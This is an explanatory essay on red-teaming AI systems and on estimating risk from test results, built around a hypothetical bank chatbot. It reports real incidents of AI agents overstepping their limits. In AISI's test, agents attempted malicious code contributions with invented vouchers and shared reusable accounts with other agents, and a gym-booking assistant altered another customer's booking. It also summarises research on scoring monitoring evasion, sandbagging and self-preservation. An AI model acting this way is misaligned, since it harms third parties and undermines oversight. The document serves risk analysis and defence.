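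Planned and open searches therefore work well together. The bank might reserve a fifth of its testing time for people who don't have to follow the grid, ideally including some who didn't help design it. When they find a failure that fits no cell, the bank can add a category and look for similar failures.

### Problems that start before testing

Both kinds of search require an existing system. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* argues that red teaming should start earlier, because some failures result from decisions that developers made before writing any code. It proposes questioning a system at seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. It calls this macro-level red teaming, and calls tests of the model alone micro-level.

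At the first stage, the bank would ask whether it needs a chatbot at all, and what the chatbot must never do. At the design stage, it might decide that no chatbot should be able to both change an address and post a card, which would remove a cell from the grid at little cost. At retirement, it would check what happens to customers' data in old backups and whether any other system still depends on the chatbot.

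The paper also recommends passing information in both directions. If tests of the model show that it picks up rules from customers' letters, the people responsible for the whole system should reconsider which letters it reads. If the bank starts using the chatbot for mortgages, its testers need to add new harms to their grid. For emergent risks, the paper recommends modelling how an attacker might exploit interactions between agents, people and tools, as well as individual components.

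Testing should continue after release because behaviour can change as customers, data and other systems change. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* cites the Cloud Security Alliance's guide to red teaming AI agents, among other sources, on this point. A bank could repeat a small, fixed part of its grid every month and investigate any cell whose results change.

This is a conceptual paper with no experiments, so it can't show how many failures the wider approach would prevent. Its definition of red teaming also covers much of what others would call design review, monitoring or management. A small test team can't do all of that, but it can insist that the work gets done. According to the paper, coordination between departments is likely to be a serious difficulty.

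### When to stop

The bank eventually has to decide whether more testing is worth the cost. If the tests are random, it can estimate the chance that the next run will reveal a new type of failure. I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed a method for this while working on the German Enigma ciphers during the Second World War, according to *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012).

Suppose the bank picks 500 requests at random from a large collection, runs each one and finds 12 types of failure, each exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate is

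chance of a new type on the next run ≈ types seen exactly once / number of runs = 12/500 = 2.4%

This works because we can remove one of the 500 runs at random and treat it as the next run. There is a 12 in 500 chance that it shows a failure that none of the other 499 showed. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) cites a proof that the estimate is, on average, very close to the true probability, whatever the distribution of items. A single estimate can still be some way off. Here, a rough 95% range is 1% to 4%.

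If each run costs £5 to carry out and check, finding another new type will cost about £5/0.024, or £208. The bank can stop testing when that cost exceeds what it thinks finding a new type is worth, although it should remember that a rare type may be the most harmful.

If all 12 types had appeared at least twice, the estimate would be zero, but the bank could still have missed some. A failure that occurs once in 1,000 runs has a 61% chance of not appearing in 500. The estimate also depends on how testers define a type. A tester who treats a leaked balance and a leaked address as different failures will count more types, and probably more that have appeared only once, than one who counts both as leaks.

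The method assumes that the runs are independent and that the bank picks them all in the same way. A directed search breaks both assumptions, because each result affects the choice of the next test. The error can go in either direction:

- If testers follow up each of the 12 failures with ten similar tests, they will probably see every type again. The estimate falls to zero, although they have learned nothing about the parts of the grid they haven't tried.
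- If they must make every test different from earlier ones, they may see each type only once. The estimate then stays high even when few types remain.

CART returns to weak categories and also requires variety, so a Good–Turing estimate based on its results could be too high or too low, and nobody could tell which from the count alone. The estimate also doesn't apply to real attackers, who don't pick their requests at random.

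The estimate can still help direct a search if the bank applies it to each category separately. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* describes an algorithm that estimates the chance that the next request to each of several sources will produce something new and interesting. Suppose 100 random tests in category A produce the same failure 40 times, while 100 in category B produce four different failures once each. CART's version of Thompson sampling would almost always choose A. The Good–Turing estimate is zero for A and 4% for B, so a bank that wants to find new types should test B next. The tests within each category would have to stay random, or the estimates would fail for the same reason as before.

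As a compromise, the bank could spend most of its budget on directed tests and set aside 500 random runs that nobody changes in response to earlier findings. Only the random runs would count towards the stopping rule. For the directed tests, the bank can record how many attempts each cell has had since the last new type of failure. That number helps show where the search has slowed down, but the bank shouldn't turn it into a probability.

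## From test results to risk estimates and controls

When the bank stops testing, it has a list of failures and a count of runs. To decide which controls to pay for, it needs to estimate how often each failure will happen in use and how much damage it will do.

### Ten runs out of 122

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well AI agents could hack into simulated computer networks. It gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block hacking attempts. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions that agents took on the live internet, across 10 of the 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

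Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2%. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval, which allows for chance in a sample of this size, would be 4.5% to 14.4%. But AISI tested seven models, and they behaved very differently.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5% to 14.5% |
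| The other five | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.5% to 14.4% |

The pooled rate is less than half the rate for Mythos 5, and it depends on how many times AISI ran that model. The separate rates are therefore better for choosing a model, although they are less precise.

The runs were not independent either. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. Statisticians allow for linked results by dividing the number of runs by

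1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

where *m* is the number of runs in each linked group and *ρ* measures how alike their results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Suppose the groups contained ten runs each and *ρ* was 0.3. The divisor would be 3.7, so the 122 runs would be worth only about 33 independent ones, and the interval would widen to roughly 3% to 22%. Nobody has published the real value of *ρ* for these runs.

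### From a test to actual use

A failure rate in a test is only one part of a forecast. For a given kind of situation,

expected harmful cases = number of uses × chance that the situation arises × chance that the system misbehaves in it × chance that the safeguards fail

Suppose the bank's agents carry out a million tasks a year, and one in 1,000 is impossible by permitted means. If the agents overstep their instructions in 8.2% of those and safeguards stop nine cases out of ten, the bank can expect about eight harmful cases a year. Without safeguards it can expect 82, or 82,000 if every task were also as difficult as AISI's. The test rate is the same in all three estimates, so the bank also has to find out how many such tasks its agents face and how often its safeguards work.

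The test rate may not apply to the bank's agents, because most companies would leave the classifiers on and restrict internet access. AISI also found that in some runs a mistake in the prompt had led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond its scope. But in other runs agents overstepped even though they had the instructions they needed.

It is also uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people, according to the technical report quoted by Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI. AISI had not specifically told the agents to avoid social engineering (manipulating people to get past security). An agent that mistook the whole internet for part of the exercise might behave better when deployed at a bank, or it might make the same mistake there. Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet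 and missing filters. AISI had not anticipated their severity, but that is weak evidence that the behaviour was emergent in any stricter sense than being unforeseen by the testers.

Rates measured in tests can also be too low because agents are used under different conditions. Agents in use may run for months, meet determined fraudsters or gain new tools, and an agent that recognises a test may behave better during it.

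### When no run fails

A test with no failures also needs an interval. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the test leaves reasonably plausible:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a system shows no failures in n random runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 random runs without a failure, the true rate could still be about 1%, or 10,000 failures in a million uses.

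In the earlier example, the chatbot leaked a balance once in 100,000 conversations, which cost the bank about £5,000 a year. If the bank tested 300 conversations and found no leaks, the true rate could still be 1,000 times as high, with an annual loss of £5 million. To lower that upper limit to one leak in 100,000, the bank would need 300,000 test conversations without a leak. This is one reason to test the transfer limit or the database permissions directly, since ordinary software either allows a request or refuses it.

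Like the Good–Turing estimate, the rule requires a random sample of the situations the bank cares about, so the bank learns very little about loans from 300 failure-free conversations about opening hours.

### How the kind of behaviour changes the estimate

Multiplying a rate by the number of uses works well for independent accidents. For other failures, the bank also has to ask whether they share a cause, whether one leads to another and whether an opponent can repeat them at will. The table starts from the same leak rate of one in 100,000 conversations and assumes a million conversations, at £500 per leak.

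| How the leaks occur | Number of leaks | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | About 10 a year | £5,000 a year |
| From a shared cause that arises one year in ten | About 100 in a bad year, otherwise none | £50,000 in a bad year |
| Each leak leads to 0.9 more on average | About 100 a year | £50,000 a year |
| A fraudster repeats one 200 times a day, and the bank takes three days to notice | 600 per attack | £300,000 per attack |

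Harmful tendencies are likely to have a shared cause across copies of a model, because every copy has had the same training. The average loss may be no higher than if the copies failed independently, but the bank needs enough money to survive a year when many copies fail together. It also can't rely on copies to check one another. If two reviewers each miss 10% of errors, only 1% get past both when their misses are independent, but 10% do when they miss the same errors. HCAMag's *New report warns of rising risks in multi-agent AI deployments* lists such shared blind spots among the risks of building a team of agents on similar models.

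The spread of failures matters most for self-organisation. As with the electricity prices, the total number of failures depends on *g*, which here is the average number of further failures that each failure causes. If *g* is below 1, one initial failure leads to an average total of 1/(1 − *g*) failures, including the first, so raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.9 increases the total from two to ten.

For adversarial brittleness, the bank should estimate the chance that someone will find a working attack, then multiply it by the damage they could do before the bank stops them. Noticing the attack in the table after one day instead of three would cut its cost by two thirds, even though the chatbot would be just as easy to deceive.

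The risks from in-context learning and compositional reasoning depend more on circumstances. For in-context learning, the bank needs to know how often the chatbot reads enough misleading examples to change its behaviour, and whether outsiders can supply them. For compositional reasoning, it needs to know how often a risky combination comes up. Suppose 1% of sessions involve a change of address and 1% involve a new card, independently of each other. Only one session in 10,000 would involve both, so a random test of 300 sessions would have about a 3% chance of including the combination. It is better to test the combination deliberately and estimate its frequency separately.

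### Predicting failures from component scores

Some failures are too dangerous to count in real use. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, try to predict one such failure from cheaper tests. Loss of control means that an AI system operates outside effective human control and that regaining control is very difficult or impossible. They score each model on three factors:

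- misaligned motive (*M*), which covers curiosity, self-preservation, power-seeking, favouring AI over people, and sycophancy (seeking approval at the expense of truth or safety)
- harm-enabling capability (*C*), which covers acting autonomously, hacking, and knowledge relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- monitoring evasion (*E*), which covers awareness of its situation, sandbagging, deception, persuasion and sabotage.

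These 13 aspects each get a score from 0 to 1, based on 29 tasks in all. The score for each factor is the average of its aspects, and the overall score is

loss-of-control score = *M* × *C* × *E*

Multiplying factor scores of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5 gives a model an overall score of 0.12. If any factor is zero, the overall score is also zero, because the researchers believe that a model needs all three to escape control.

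To validate the score, they built 20 scenarios in isolated environments, with 20 versions of each. A model failed only if it carried out the harmful action and a monitor, GPT-4.1, didn't detect it. Across 13 models, the correlation between the overall score and the average failure rate was 0.84, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relation. For individual scenarios, scored on the relevant aspects only, it was 0.57. Squaring these correlations shows that the score accounts for about 71% of the variation between models but only 32% between combinations of model and scenario. The score is therefore more useful for ranking models than for predicting where a particular model will fail.

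Even the ranking is uncertain. With only 13 models, a correlation of 0.84 has a 95% interval of about 0.54 to 0.95, and five of the models belong to the Qwen family. The researchers also designed the scenarios around the same aspects they had scored, which makes some correlation likely.

Several details make the score harder to interpret:

- One measure of curiosity is how often a model asks for clarification when a request is ambiguous. Asking more often raises its risk score, yet the bank would want its chatbot to ask which account a customer meant.
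- Averaging can hide a serious weakness. A model that scores 1 for deception and 0 for the other four kinds of evasion gets 0.2, the same as a model that scores 0.2 on all five.
- In one published scenario, the agent's instructions tell it to keep a hidden copy of malicious code. An agent that does so may be following orders rather than pursuing a motive of its own.

The overall score is also not a probability. The models scored between 0.06 and 0.17, but one of them, Qwen3.5-27B, failed in 32% of the cases. To turn that model's score into an expected loss, the bank would need to know how often similar situations arise and what they cost. The framework does not estimate either, nor does it measure how far a failure spreads between agents or how often an outside attacker can repeat it. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that multiplying the factors leaves out finer interactions between them,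 and that their work needs more realistic simulations.

The separate factors may be more informative than the total. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capabilities, but Gemini failed more often, which the researchers attribute to monitoring evasion. On average, models scored 0.71 for recognising that they were being monitored and 0.21 for their inclination to sabotage the monitoring. A tester who measured only capability, or only awareness, would have missed these differences.

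### Controls and the evidence for them

The table gives a warning sign and possible controls for each kind of behaviour. "None found" means that none of the studies cited so far tested the control directly, though others may have.

| Kind | Warning sign | Control | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | Accuracy falls as misleading examples accumulate | Limit untrusted text | Indirect: more examples had more influence in some models. Direct test: none found |
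| Compositional reasoning | Safe tools cause harm in a certain order | Restrict sequences of tools and review whole sessions | None found |
| Self-organisation | Agents write to a shared place without being asked, or a planted error spreads | Cut connections and stop the whole group | Weak: influence faded in a chain of three agents, in a study with few runs. Stopping a whole group: none found |
| Adversarial brittleness | New attacks succeed after a fix | Train on known attacks | Mixed: it stopped the old attack on a Go program, but new opponents still won about 90% of games |
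| | | Cap the damage from each attack | The limit follows from the rule if the software enforces it. Effect on total fraud: none found |
| Harmful tendencies | Conduct changes with a bonus, an audit label or the format of the training data | Correct the reward, retrain the model and monitor it | Partial: inoculation prompting reduced wider misalignment by 75 to 90%, but misconduct could return on cue. Retraining reduced failures in one model |

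Huang and colleagues tried to reduce the failure rate of Qwen3.5-27B. They trained one version on good examples for all five motives, and another on examples for only the three motives where the model had scored above 0.3 (self-preservation, favouring AI and sycophancy). Both versions failed in 25% of cases, down from 32%. The broad training lowered the average score on five tests of general ability from 86.2 to 83.5, while the targeted training lowered it only to 85.7.

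They also told the monitor which forms of evasion the model was best at. This reduced the original model's failure rate from 32% to 30%, a drop so small that chance might explain it. With both the targeted training and the better-informed monitor, the model still carried out a harmful action undetected in 22% of cases, so the bank could not rely on these controls alone.

This is the best evidence here for matching controls to a diagnosis, since the targeted training reduced failures as much as the broad training and did less damage to the model's other abilities. However, the researchers distinguished between possible motives, not between kinds of emergence, and tested only one model. They also didn't compare either kind of training with a general control such as removing the agent's access to sensitive files.

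General controls can work without anyone identifying the cause of a behaviour. In the AISI incident, a reviewer refused the malicious code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in an isolated environment. Neither needed to know whether the agent had learned from its prompt, combined several skills or acquired a harmful tendency. AISI points out that in several cases the margin of safety was narrow and depended on human vigilance, so the bank would do better to have software enforce its most important limits.

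Diagnosis can also be wrong. Suppose a matched control prevents 90% of the harm when the bank has identified the right cause and none otherwise. If the bank is right 60% of the time, the control prevents 54% of the harm on average. A transfer limit that prevents 80% whatever the cause would do better. If the two work independently, together they prevent about 91%, since the limit stops 80% of the harm that the matched control misses.

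But general controls also miss some failures. If the chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage, it has used no forbidden tool and exceeded no limit. To prevent this, the bank has to check the advice and correct whatever makes the chatbot give it. General limits also inconvenience some honest customers, and the bank can use a diagnosis to work out where it may safely relax them.

It therefore makes sense to start with general limits on money, data and access, then add matched controls for harm that those limits can't prevent or can prevent only with unacceptable drawbacks. AISI's plans combine the two. It is tightening internet access and adding live monitoring, which help whatever the cause. It will also check that its tasks can be solved by the intended route, which addresses one suspected cause.

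Some controls are beyond any one organisation's reach. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, therefore sort systems by who governs the agents:

- Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. The bank could stop all ten chatbots on its complaints queue.
- Under federated governance, several organisations share an environment and agree on rules. If the bank joined a marketplace for loans, it could switch off its own agent but would need the others' cooperation to stop a harmful pattern.
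- In open environments, agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority. The bank may not even know who runs the agent that is negotiating with it.

The same collusion between agents could occur in all three cases, but the bank has full power to apply the control in the table, stopping the whole group, only in the first. The bank should check that it has the power to apply a control before choosing it.

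### What official bodies ask for

Official guidance mostly sorts controls by the type of system, the stage of its life cycle or the harm to be avoided. NIST is adapting SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls, to AI. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines an overlay as a fully specified set of controls, with guidance, made by tailoring a standard baseline. NIST plans five overlays, for generative assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers.

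None of these is a kind of emergence, although the separate overlay for groups of agents can cover failures that testing a single agent would miss. The overlays also concentrate on the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, so they cover a leaked account balance well but are harder to apply to bad mortgage advice.

Progress on the overlays has been slow. Digital Health Insights reported that NIST expected to publish a first draft overlay for comment early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In October 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026) still offered only an annotated outline, for predictive AI. NIST had renamed the project because an executive order told US agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but the overlays still cover ordinary AI systems.

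The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary and helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act. It organises its safety commitments around serious harms, including loss of control, cyber attacks and harmful manipulation. Any of these harms could result from several kinds of emergent behaviour, or from causes unrelated to emergent behaviour.

Emergence has a clearer place in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), joint guidance from six security agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US that NSA (2026) announced on 30 April. The guidance divides the risks of AI agents into five classes: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability. Under behaviour, the sub-heading "Emergent capabilities and unpredictable behaviour" covers abilities that designers did not anticipate, unstable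 interactions between agents and unexpected sequences of tools, so it roughly combines emergent abilities, self-organisation and compositional reasoning. Deception, misaligned goals and malicious attacks have separate sub-headings, and failures that cascade from one agent to another come mainly under structure.

The agencies do not match controls to these classes one by one. They arrange their advice by whether an organisation is designing, developing, deploying or operating an agent. A few items concern emergence directly, such as probing for unexpected abilities and testing several agents together. Many more would limit damage whatever its cause:

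- isolating agents from one another
- requiring a person's approval for important steps
- returning to an earlier version when behaviour becomes unpredictable
- automatically reducing an agent's permissions when it does something unexpected.

The agencies also advise using agents only for low-risk tasks that do not involve sensitive information. That would rule out most of what the bank wants its chatbot to do, and the guidance gives no failure rate at which a bank could safely use agents for other tasks.

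In a case from August 2026, a customer's AI assistant changed an Australian gym's booking system without approval to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo the removal. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) placed the incident in the agencies' class for misaligned goals and unintended behaviour, not the one for emergence. Someone else might call it reward hacking or an unexpected combination of tools. Whichever label is right, the gym could have prevented the damage by not letting one customer's assistant change another customer's booking.
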